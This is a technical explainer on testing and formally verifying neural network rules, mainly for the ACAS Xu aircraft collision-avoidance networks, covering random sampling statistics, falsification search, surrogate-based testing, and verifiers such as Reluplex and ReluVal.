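Even millions of random tests can miss rare failures. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, with random starting positions and speeds. About 1,700 ended in a near mid-air collision, and the ownship was flying no faster than 452 ft/s in any of these. They found a failure at 882 ft/s by working backwards from collisions instead.

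### Why ACAS Xu is different

The ACAS Xu networks had plenty of training examples. The table they were trained on covers the whole input range with a grid, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes training on all of its roughly 120 million points. The networks also don't have to extrapolate to greater distances, because in the system that Bak and Tran describe, any intruder farther away than 60,760 ft automatically gets the "clear of conflict" advisory. The distant, slow region lies just inside that limit.

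The grid does leave gaps, and the network has to interpolate between grid points. If a table had 12 evenly spaced intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s, only 0 would satisfy the rule's limit of 60 ft/s.

The networks' main weakness is that they only approximate the table. The table has 120 million points with five scores each, so each of the 45 networks approximates about 13 million scores with 13,305 adjustable numbers, or roughly 1,000 scores per number. When two scores are close, a small error can change the advisory. If the table scores COC at 10 and weak left at 10.4, where lower is better, errors of 0.3 in opposite directions change the scores to 10.3 and 10.1, and the network advises a turn.

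*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* measures this effect on the single large network that preceded the 45 small ones. With ordinary training, which penalizes the size of each error, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. A penalty designed to keep the best advisory ranked first raised this to 90 to 94 per cent. Newer networks for simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X also make errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares such networks with every point in their tables. The best designs matched at least 97 per cent of the points, and a small extra table supplied the right answers for the rest.

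The way the inputs represent direction can also cause errors. The intruder's direction θ runs from −π to π, and both ends mean directly behind the ownship. When an intruder crosses behind the ownship, θ jumps from one extreme to the other even though the intruder has hardly moved. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right during such a jump, a few seconds before impact. They consider the jump a likely cause.

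### How closely the networks match the tables

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* compares lookup tables with five of the published networks, the first for each previous advisory. The percentages below show how often the network and the table gave the same advisory.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table gives COC | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
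|---|---|---|
| COC | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks agree with the tables far more often when no turn is needed. COC covers large, fairly uniform areas of the table, while the turn advisories meet along narrow and complicated boundaries. A weak left in place of a strong left also counts as a disagreement, so the figures for turns don't mean that the networks miss 30 to 43 per cent of the necessary alerts.

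The networks probably didn't learn from the tables used in the comparison. Each of these tables has about 90 million states, including ten values of τ, whereas the training grid had about 24 million for each previous advisory, and the networks cover only nine values of τ. The comparison also cites a 2020 standard for ACAS Xu, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues published their work on the networks in 2017. Some disagreements may therefore reflect changes to the tables. It is also unclear whether the comparison tested each network only on its own value of τ. The original training data would help explain the disagreements, but *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes them as unavailable.

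Even so, the rule for distant, slow intruders applies only beyond 55,947 ft, where these networks probably do comparatively well. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 95 per cent of the table's advisories are COC at distances above 10,000 ft, compared with 15 per cent below 5,000 ft. The paper's own networks also became less accurate at shorter distances.

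One known source of error at long range is a penalty that starts abruptly. The table in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* adds this penalty to COC when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other, so that the system doesn't end an alert too early. The network fitted the jump badly, especially far from the ownship. The researchers improved the fit by training without the penalty and adding it back afterwards. Those networks had 45 units per layer and the published ones have 50, so the published networks may not have this correction. In the distant, slow region, the penalty can apply only when the intruder is within about 7 degrees of the ownship's nose.

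That is a small part of the region, but one bad point is enough to break a rule. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* reports 34 networks that violate Property 2, so each ranks COC as the worst advisory for at least one distant, slow intruder. Approximation may not explain every case, since the lookup tables also break Property 2 for some previous advisories.

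## How can the rule be tested by running the model?

A tester can look for violations of the rule for distant, slow intruders with only a copy of the network and a way to generate inputs. The steps below use Property 12, which requires N₃,₃ to advise clear of conflict throughout the region, but they work for any rule that requires a particular decision.

1. Choose the extreme features. Here they are the distance and the two speeds.
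2. Set their ranges. Property 12 supplies one end of each, and the network's input range supplies the other, so distance runs from 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft.
3. Choose ranges for the remaining features. Here both angles run from −π to π.
4. Draw a random value for every feature from its range, so that every input lies in the premise region.
5. Scale the values as the network expects, run it and work out the decision. The ACAS Xu advisory is the one with the lowest score, so a tester who picks the highest will get the check backwards.
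6. Compare the decision with the required one. Save each failing input with all five scores and the name of the network, so that other people can reproduce the failure.

It also helps to simplify a counterexample by moving its features one at a time to round or typical values, keeping each change only if the failure persists. If changing a feature makes the failure disappear, that feature is probably one of its causes.

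To test a decision-keeping rule, the tester copies an ordinary input, sets the extreme features in the copy to extreme values and compares the two decisions. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* introduces *NOMOS*, a language that automates comparisons of this kind. The user writes a condition on the inputs, the code that runs the model and a condition on the outputs. A program then takes an input, usually from the test set, alters it, discards the pair if it breaks the input condition and otherwise compares the results. With 5,000 test cases per property, NOMOS found violations of 24 out of 30 properties, most of which concerned the direction of a feature's effect. For four of the six properties without violations, the feature hardly ever affected a decision, so the models passed trivially.

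### Where to draw the inputs

Only about 2 in 10,000 inputs drawn from the whole input range land in the distant, slow region. A tester who wants 1,000 useful inputs would have to generate about 5 million this way, but only 1,000 by drawing directly from the region.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) examines N₂,₇, the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 60 seconds. It finds that the network breaks Property 2, by ranking COC as the worst advisory, in at least 2.35 per cent of the region. If the share is exactly 2.35 per cent, 126 draws from the region have a 95 per cent chance of including a counterexample. A tester drawing from the whole range would need about 640,000 draws for the same chance.

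### What a run of passes shows

Suppose that a share p of the premise region fails. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failing share that is still reasonably compatible with n passes:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

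| Inputs tested, all passing | Failing share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | below about 3% |
| 1,000 | below about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | below about 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | below about 0.0003% |

The limit never reaches zero, so a model can pass every random test and still make errors. In *QuantifyML*, Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021) tested a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits. They took one image of each digit and considered every image that differs from it by at most one brightness step per pixel. For three of the digits, the tree classified all 10,000 random variations correctly. An exact count showed that it was right on 99.99 per cent of all such images, so the sample had missed some errors.

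If a tester samples all 45 ACAS Xu networks and makes a separate statement about each at 95 per cent confidence, at least one of those statements is quite likely to be false. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 45 together, the tester needs to raise the limit for each network to about 6.8/n, where 6.8 is the natural logarithm of 45/0.05.

The failing share also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines it for Property 2 as the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region breaks the rule, and computes lower and upper limits on it instead of sampling. A uniform draw gives every direction the same weight, though some directions are much harder than others. Only about one direction in fifty can bring the two aircraft close together if neither turns, so about 20 of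 1,000 uniform draws test a collision course. If all 20 pass, the failing share among collision courses could still be as high as about 15 per cent. It is therefore better to draw a separate, full-sized sample from those directions.

### Why a test set can mislead

Many developers check a model only on its test set, without drawing new inputs. Usman and colleagues compared this practice with counting all the inputs in a region. They labelled 324,193 inputs with one of the published ACAS Xu networks and trained a smaller, four-layer network on the result. The small network was right on 96.0 per cent of its test set. Of the 162,096 inputs used to check the rules, 228 lay in the distant, slow region, and the network satisfied Property 2 on all of them.

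For the count, they translated the network into a program in C, and a tool called CBMC turned the program into a large formula of true-or-false variables. A second tool then estimated how many inputs make the formula true. By this estimate, the network satisfied Property 2 on only 73.56 per cent of the region.

Bad luck can't plausibly explain the gap, because if 26 per cent of even draws failed, the chance of 228 passes in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The test inputs can't have been an even sample of what the tool counted. An even draw from the networks' input range would also have put only about 32 of the 162,096 inputs in the region, not 228. The tool's count may be uneven too. If it includes every number that the computer can store, it gives more weight to small values, because floating-point numbers are packed more densely near zero. The figure of 73.56 per cent is therefore good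 evidence that the small network has faults that its test set missed, but a poor basis for estimating how often it would fail in flight.

Other regions contained no test inputs, so the test set could not have revealed failures there. One example is the region for Property 4, which forbids a "clear of conflict" advisory when a slower aircraft is close ahead. The count showed that the small network satisfied this property on only 0.39 per cent of the region. However, the method is too slow for larger models. Counting for Property 2 on the small network took almost an hour, and Usman and colleagues could not analyse a network of the original size.

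### Why corners are not enough

Another shortcut is to test only the corners of the premise region, where every feature is at one end of its range. Ordinary software is often tested in a similar way. Herbold and Haar (2020) explain in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* that if a loop works for zero, one and the maximum number of repetitions, it should also work for the numbers in between. They argue that this reasoning doesn't fully apply to machine learning, because the inputs interact and the distribution of the data matters as well as individual values.

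Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the region has 2⁵ = 32 corners. Both angles are −π or π at every corner, which puts the intruder directly behind the ownship and flying away from it. This is about the safest encounter in the region, and a test of only the corners would never include an intruder ahead.

Failures inside a region can also escape when the corners represent different situations. Take a network with two ReLU units that watches an object at distance d with closing speed v, computes

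s = 0.25 × max(0, v + 8) − 0.5 × max(0, v) − 0.5d

and raises an alert if s is positive. The rule requires no alert when d is between 2 and 4 and v is between −8 and 8.

| d | v | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | −1 | no alert |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | no alert |
| 4 | −8 | −2 | no alert |
| 4 | 8 | −2 | no alert |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | alert |

All four corners pass, but a quarter of the region fails. The score rises as v goes from −8 to 0 and then falls again, so the worst case lies in the middle of an edge. Ten random inputs would have a 94 per cent chance of finding the fault. Corners are still worth adding to a random sample, because they take little compute to test and random draws almost never hit them exactly. Corners alone are enough only when something is known about the model's shape, such as that it is monotonic in every feature.

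### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, a tester can do better than random draws by using each result to choose the next input. This requires a number that shows how close an input is to breaking the rule. For Property 12, a suitable margin is

g(x) = (COC score) − (lowest of the other four scores).

When g is positive, the network advises a turn and breaks the rule. The search looks for the largest value of g within the premise region.

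One way is to follow the gradient, which gives the slope of the margin in each feature. The search program moves each feature in the direction that raises the margin, puts any feature that has left the region back at its limit, and repeats. In the two-unit network above, the score s can serve as the margin. At d = 3 and v = −7, the score is −1.25, with a slope of −0.5 in distance and 0.25 in speed. With a step of 8 times the slope, distance would drop to −1, so the program puts it back at its limit of 2, and speed rises to −5. The score is now −0.25. The next step raises the speed to −3 and the score to 0.25, and the network gives a false alert. The search can get stuck on a small peak where g is still negative, so testers usually restart it from many points.

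*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) describes a program that avoids gradients, partly because a ReLU network has none at its bends. The program first turns the rule into a goal. If the rule is that one score must not exceed the others, the goal is to make that score as high as possible. For Properties 1, 2 and 12, the program looks for inputs with a high COC score. The goal is only a rough guide because the other scores may rise too, so the program also checks the rule itself on every input it tries.

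It then works in rounds:

- It draws a batch of random inputs from the current box, which at the start is the whole premise region, and stops if any of them breaks the rule.
- Otherwise it separates the inputs that came closest to the goal from the rest.
- It picks one of the good inputs and one feature at random, and trims the range of that feature to cut away poor inputs while keeping the good one.
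- It draws the next batch from the smaller box.

The search stops when it finds a counterexample, reaches a time limit, or has made the box very narrow. Das and Mohalik tried it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with ten safety properties. It found a counterexample in every case that the other verification tools had reported as unsafe. In most of these cases it was faster than the two tools they compared it with, *NNENUM* and *Neurify*, often by orders of magnitude. Any counterexample it reports is real, because the program has run the network on it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is safe, because the trimming may have removed the part of the region that contained the failures.

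### MLCheck

The gradient method needs access to the inside of the model, and the box-trimming method needs the model's scores, but some models return only a decision. *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tests such models by building a second model, called a surrogate, that imitates the one under test, and then looking for counterexamples in the surrogate.

The user states the rule in Python, with "assume" statements for the inputs and an "assert" statement for the output. In this style, and with clear of conflict as decision number 0, Property 12 would take four lines:

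```
Assume('x[0] >= 55947.691')
Assume('x[3] >= 1145')
Assume('x[4] <= 60')
Assert('mut.predict(x) == 0')
```

Here x[0] is the distance, x[3] and x[4] are the two speeds, and "mut" stands for the model under test. The angles, x[1] and x[2], don't appear because the rule doesn't restrict them. Sharma and colleagues did not test ACAS Xu, but their language allows rules of this kind. An option in the tool keeps each feature between its smallest and largest values in the training data.

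MLCheck then goes through a loop.

1. It runs the tested model on random inputs and records the decisions.
2. It trains the surrogate on these records. The surrogate is either a decision tree or a small neural network, by default with two hidden layers of ten units.
3. It translates the surrogate into a logical formula and adds the assumptions and the opposite of the assertion. A solution to the combined formula is an input in the premise region on which the surrogate breaks the rule.
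4. It passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which either finds a solution or reports that there is none. By ruling out earlier solutions and asking again, MLCheck can collect several candidates.
5. It runs the tested model on each candidate. If the model breaks the rule too, the candidate is a genuine counterexample.
6. If the two models disagree, it adds the input and the tested model's decision to the records, and retrains the surrogate once it has collected several such cases.

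The loop stops at a limit set by the user, which was 1,000 samples in the experiments. Retraining corrects the surrogate in the places that matter most, those where it wrongly predicted a failure.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method and demonstrates the solver step on a small decision tree for loans. The tree classifies its five training examples correctly, but it breaks the rule that a longer work contract must never lead to a smaller loan. Z3 returns two applicants who both have an income of 30,000 dollars. The one with a contract length of 9 gets a high loan, and the one with a length of 10 gets a medium loan. The rule fails where the tree switches from one branch to another, and random pairs could easily miss that point.

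Sharma and Wehrheim compared their surrogate method with property-based testing and adaptive random testing on 90 models. Property-based testing generates random inputs for a rule that the user has stated, while adaptive random testing chooses each new input to be far from the earlier ones. The surrogate method found violations in 68 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and property-based testing in 42. Ten of the models came from a training algorithm with monotone constraints, and only the surrogate method found violations in any of these, in two of the ten. It also found no violations in nine models where at least one of the other methods did. All nine came from two data sets on which the models had low accuracy, and the surrogates seem to have imitated them badly.

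### A trojan test as an extreme-value check

One of the properties that Sharma and colleagues tested with MLCheck has almost exactly the form of a required-decision rule. In a trojan attack, someone trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. If T is the set of features in the trigger, tᵢ their values and z the chosen answer, the attack works on every input when

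for every x: if xᵢ = tᵢ for each i in T, then f(x) = z.

This is the rule from the first section with T in place of J and each extreme range reduced to a single value, while the remaining features can take any value. In the experiments, the trigger values were random shades rather than extremes, and the attacker chose the required answer, so a counterexample here is an image on which the attack fails. The tool still has to hold a few features fixed and find values of all the others that change the decision.

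Sharma and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 100 pixels, with triggers in the top left corner. They added either 1,000 or 10,000 images to the training data, each with the trigger and labelled with the attacker's target answer. Adding more of these images makes the attack more reliable and counterexamples harder to find. Four triggers, two target answers and two network designs gave 16 cases for each number of added images. The table shows the number of cases in which each method found a counterexample in at least one of 20 runs.

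| Method | 1,000 trigger images | 10,000 trigger images |
|---|---|---|
| MLCheck, neural network surrogate | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| MLCheck, decision tree surrogate | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Adaptive random testing | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Property-based testing | error | error |

The neural network surrogate succeeded in every run, while the decision tree failed completely on the harder cases. When there are many features, a network imitates another network better than a tree does. Property-based testing typically ran for about 40 minutes, then stopped with a message that it could not satisfy the assumptions. Sharma and colleagues suspect that 100 features were too many for the tool. The rule also fixes several pixels at exact values, which random images almost never have, so the tool may have wasted nearly all its draws on inputs outside the premise region.

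MLCheck was also tested on a decision-keeping rule, that changing only a person's gender should not alter a model's decision. On two data sets with six models each, the better version of MLCheck found more violations than two specialised tools in 10 of the 12 cases.

If MLCheck's solver finds no counterexample, the result holds for the surrogate but may not hold for the tested model. Sharma and colleagues also expect the solver to scale poorly to images with thousands of pixels. ACAS Xu's networks are much smaller, with five inputs each, but the networks and their scores are public, so a tester can search them directly and has less need of a surrogate.

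### Crashes and wrong decisions

Extreme numbers can also break the software that trains and runs a model. Herbold and Haar looked for such faults with smoke tests, which check only that a program's basic functions work without crashing. They wrote 22 tests for algorithms that classify data and 15 for algorithms that group it. Some use numbers close to the largest that the usual 64-bit format can store, about 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸. Others use values close to zero, a single huge outlier, or features that are all zero.

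Herbold and Haar ran these tests on 72 algorithms in three widely used libraries, *Weka*, *scikit-learn* and *Spark MLlib*, and found 11 previously unknown bugs. Eight of them appeared in the test with the largest numbers. One made seven Weka algorithms recurse endlessly until memory ran out, and another, in scikit-learn, also exhausted the available memory. They concede that such data may be uncommon in practice, but note that an attacker could supply them deliberately to bring a service down. Testing only the default settings of each algorithm could have missed six of the bugs.

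Researchers are still developing tests for machine learning software. *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (Krodinger, Hajdari and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) deal with the libraries. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) deals with faulty arithmetic in the applications built on them.

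Smoke tests are simple to apply because they look only for crashes, which can be recognised without any rule about the right decision. For the same reason, they can't replace an extreme-value check. One of Herbold and Haar's smoke tests trains a model on values between 0 and 1 and then runs it on values between 100 and 101. This is close to an extreme-value check, but it revealed no bugs, because a model passes as long as it returns an answer. The two-unit network from the previous section, which learned from objects at distances up to 4, would pass such a test at distance 20, even though it raises a false alert there with 97 per cent confidence.

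## How can the rule be proved for every input in its range?

Even if every test passes, the rule may still fail for a small share of inputs. A proof excludes that possibility. The usual method is what logicians call proof by refutation, in which a verifier (a program that tries to prove rules about a model) uses the model's exact weights to search for a counterexample. If the verifier can show that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the premise region.

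To prove a rule, the verifier searches for an input that breaks it. For Property 1, it searches for a distant, slow intruder with a "clear of conflict" (COC) score above 1,500. For Property 2, it searches for one where the COC score is at least as high as each of the other four. An input breaks Property 12 if any of the other four scores is lower than the COC score, so the verifier can run a separate search for each of the four. The property is proved only if all four searches find nothing.

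### Bounding a network by hand

A very small network is enough to show how a program can rule out infinitely many inputs. It has two ReLU units and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

The rule is that y is positive whenever x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic does the network's calculation with ranges instead of numbers. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. To subtract one range from another, it subtracts the second range's upper end from the first's lower end to get the new lower end, and the second's lower end from the first's upper end to get the new upper end.

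| Range of x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₂) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The first row covers the whole region in one pass. It allows y to be as low as −0.4, so it doesn't prove the rule. It doesn't refute the rule either, because y can never be −0.4. To reach that value, the first unit would have to be 0.1, which requires x₂ to be −0.5, while the second would have to be 0.5, which requires x₂ to be 0.5. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two units sharing an input, so its ranges can be too wide, but they always include every possible value.

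Splitting the range of x₂ at 0 removes most of the imprecision in the bound on y. In each half, y is at least 0.1, and the two halves together cover the region, so the rule holds.

A verifier repeats this on a larger scale. If the range for a piece of the region is narrow enough to prove the rule there, the verifier moves on to the next piece. If not, it runs the network on a point in the piece to check for a counterexample. If the point isn't one, it cuts the piece in two. The excess width shrinks as the pieces get smaller, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Halving the range of all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network turns one piece into 32, and ten rounds of halving would produce about 10¹⁵ pieces.

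### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built in 2017, was the first verifier to handle the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities.

A ReLU unit is either on, with its output equal to its input, or off, with an output of zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear and the simplex method can check the rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, so checking them all is infeasible. Reluplex therefore puts off choosing a unit's state for as long as it can.

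1. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and at first lets them disagree. The weights become equations, and the premise region and the opposite of the rule become limits on the variables.
2. It starts with every variable at zero and uses the simplex method to bring each one within its limits.
3. It looks for a unit whose two variables disagree and changes one to match the other. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, it goes back to step 2.
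4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. Along the way it works out tighter limits for the variables. These often show that a unit must be on, or must be off, and then no split is necessary. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the case is impossible and Reluplex abandons it.

If every variable is within its limits and every unit's output is correct for its input, the values are a counterexample to the rule. If every case is impossible, the rule holds.

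In the small network, the opposite of the rule is that y is at most 0. Within the input limits, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.1, so the first unit is always on. Suppose the search reaches x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.2, with both units giving out 0.4, so that y = 0. All the equations and limits hold, but the second unit's output is wrong, since an input of −0.2 should give 0. Changing that output to 0 raises y to 0.4, which is too high. Raising x₂ to 0.4 instead raises the first unit's output to 1.0 and y to 0.6, which is even higher. After a few more attempts, Reluplex splits on the second unit. If it is on, y = x₁ + x₂ − x₂ = x₁, which is at least 0.6. If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.1. Since y is above 0 in both cases, there is no counterexample.

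Delaying the splits made a large difference. Katz and colleagues tested four general-purpose SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple problems about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the SMT solvers, including Z3, solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. In the larger experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to fix the state of all the others.

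The rules for distant, slow intruders were still expensive to check:

| Rule | Result | Networks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | proved | 41 | 394,517 s (about 4.6 days) |
| Property 1 | timed out | 4 | not given |
| Property 2 | proved | 1 | 463 s (about 8 minutes) |
| Property 2 | violated | 35 | 82,419 s (about 23 hours) |

The 41 proofs of Property 1 took an average of 2 hours 40 minutes each and needed about 1.5 million splits in total. They show only that the COC score stays below a generous limit.

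Katz and colleagues also write that they proved the networks always advise COC when the intruder is far enough away. This statement is based on the proofs of Properties 6 and 10, each of which covers only one network and only some directions. Proving Property 6 took 50 hours, and proving Property 10 took five and a half hours.

### Symbolic intervals

A year later, Wang and colleagues returned to interval bounds with a verifier called ReluVal. Its main improvement is carrying formulas through the network as well as numbers. In one of their examples, two units compute 2a + 3b and a + b, where a lies between 4 and 6 and b between 1 and 5, and the network subtracts the second from the first. Plain interval arithmetic gives 11 to 27 for the first unit and 5 to 11 for the second, so the difference could be anything from 0 to 22. If the program keeps the formulas, the difference simplifies to a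 + 2b, which runs from 6 to 16. This is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 20, without any splitting.

ReluVal can keep a unit's formula only if the unit is always on or always off over the input range. If the unit could be either, ReluVal replaces its formula with a numerical range. This happens to the second unit in the hand calculation above, so the first pass would again give −0.4 to 1.2. After the split at 0, both units are on in the upper half and the formula for y reduces to x₁. The range there, previously 0.1 to 1.2, narrows to the exact answer, 0.6 to 0.7.

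To choose which feature's range to split, ReluVal estimates how steeply the output can change with each feature and multiplies this by the width of the feature's range. It then splits the range of the feature with the largest product. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as a feature increases within a piece, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that feature's range in the piece.

Wang and colleagues ran both verifiers on the ten original properties and five new ones. The table shows the rules that concern distant intruders.

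| Rule | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 45 | more than 443,560 s | 14,603 s |
| Property 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s |
| Property 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s |
| Property 10 | 1 | 23,683 s | 11 s |
| Property 12 | 1 | 2,556 s | 0.104 s |
| Property 13 | 1 | more than 172,800 s | 148 s |

ReluVal settled Property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. On Property 2 it was barely faster than Reluplex, so the speed-up varied very widely around the 200-fold average that Wang and colleagues report.

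Property 12, the rule that requires COC for a distant, slow intruder, took a tenth of a second to check. The results table gives times but no verdicts. Wang and colleagues claim formal guarantees for all 15 properties, which implies that N₃,₃ obeys the rule, but the claim is loosely worded, since Property 2 fails on most networks. The result also covers only one of the 45 networks. Every genuine counterexample to Property 2 is an input for which a network ranks COC highest. Property 12 requires the network to rank COC lowest, so the same input would break Property 12 if that rule applied to the network. Property 12 would therefore fail on most of the other networks.

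Bounding also finds failures that searches miss. Wang and colleagues tried a well-known gradient attack on 40 ACAS Xu properties that were known to have counterexamples. The attack found counterexamples to 6 of them when it started from 10 random inputs, and to 24 when it started from 50. ReluVal found counterexamples to all 40.

A verifier that works piece by piece can also report where a rule holds. One of the rules requires N₄,₁ to advise a strong right turn at distances from 400 to 10,000 ft, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal proved that the rule holds up to about 6,402 ft and found failures beyond that. An engineer could use such a result to restrict a network to the inputs where it is reliable.

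### From days to two minutes

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest whose organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The ACAS Xu part has 186 problems. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, which makes 180 problems, and Properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each, which adds six. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem.

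| Tool | Proved | Violated | Settled, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 183 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 161 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 110 |

Three tools settled every problem, including the Property 1 problems that Reluplex had failed to settle. Some of the gain comes from better hardware. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used a graphics processor, and nnenum used a machine with 64 virtual processors. The methods have also improved. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools now tend to combine linear bounds on each unit, which are closely related to symbolic intervals, with systematic splitting into cases.

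SobolBox instead samples the region, refines the most extreme results it finds and treats them as the network's true range. Its "proved" therefore means only that a thorough search found no input that breaks the rule. It gave one wrong answer on ACAS Xu.

The competition uses only the ten original properties, so it doesn't include Property 12. Its ACAS Xu networks are very small by current standards. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, settled 129 of 200 problems on an image benchmark with larger networks, which have 3,072 inputs and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

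### Trees as if-then-else terms

SMT solvers can handle a ReLU unit as an if-then-else term: if x is at least 0 then x, else 0. Katz and colleagues used this form in their comparison with general-purpose solvers. A decision tree translates even more directly because it consists entirely of such choices. Each test becomes an if-then-else term, with lower tests nested inside the terms for the tests above them.

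The two small trees from the section on why models fail, which watch an object at distance d with closing speed v, look like this in the standard language for SMT solvers, where "ite" is short for "if-then-else":

```
(declare-const d Real)
(declare-const v Real)
(define-fun t1 () Real (ite (< d 2) 2.0 (- 1.0)))
(define-fun t2 () Real (ite (> v 6) 1.5 (- 0.5)))
(assert (>= d 2))
(assert (> (+ t1 t2) 0))
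(check-sat)
```

The last three lines make the solver check whether a distant object can set off the alert. Since d is at least 2, the first tree gives −1, so the second must give more than 1 for the alert to go off. It does when v is above 6, so the solver can return d = 2 and v = 7 as a counterexample.

The deeper tree that avoids this fault, by testing distance first, has a nested translation:

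```
(ite (< d 2) (ite (> v 6) 3.5 1.5) (- 1.5))
```

This tree gives the same scores as the two small ones except for fast, distant objects. When d is at least 2, its score is always −1.5, so the solver finds no solution and the rule holds at every speed and every greater distance. This proves the rule for the model itself because the solver works on the real tree, whereas MLCheck's solver works on an imitation of the model.

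A tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes, and its score is constant inside each box. In principle, a tester could prove a rule by running the model once in every box that overlaps the premise region. The two small trees produce only four boxes, but eight features with 50 thresholds each produce 51⁸, or about 46 trillion. A solver can rule out large groups of boxes at once, as it does above when the distance condition fixes the value of the first tree.

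### Two copies for a decision-keeping rule

A decision-keeping rule compares two inputs, so the solver needs two copies of the model. Each extreme feature has a separate variable in each copy, and the copies share one variable for every other feature.

Suppose the rule is that a high closing speed must not change the decision about a distant object. Speed is now the extreme feature. The query has one distance d and two speeds, v and v′:

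d ≥ 2, −1 ≤ v ≤ 1, 6 < v′ ≤ 8, and the decisions at (d, v) and (d, v′) differ.

The values d = 3, v = 0 and v′ = 7 solve the query for the two small trees, because the scores are −1.5 and 0.5. For the nested tree, both scores are −1.5, and the query has no solution.

Research on tree ensembles calls this kind of check sensitivity verification. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) call an ensemble sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get scores that differ by more than a set margin. They describe two earlier methods that search for such a pair. One translates the ensemble into constraints on true-or-false variables, and the other translates it into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be fractions. Their own method gives each threshold a true-or-false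 variable and adds rules that link these variables, such as the rule that a value below 3 is also below 4.

Sensitivity differs slightly from breaking a rule that the decision must stay the same, because a large change in score can leave the decision unchanged and a tiny one can change it. The definition of sensitivity also allows a limit on how far apart the two inputs may be. That limit suits fairness questions but would exclude the inputs that an extreme-value check is meant to test.

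Naik and colleagues estimate how many boxes contain an input with a partner that gets a very different score, rather than finding just one such pair. Their tool, XCount, was about ten times faster than general counting programs on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The count helps distinguish an isolated fault from a widespread one, but it isn't a failure rate, because a box that spans half the range of a feature counts the same as a narrow box between two thresholds.

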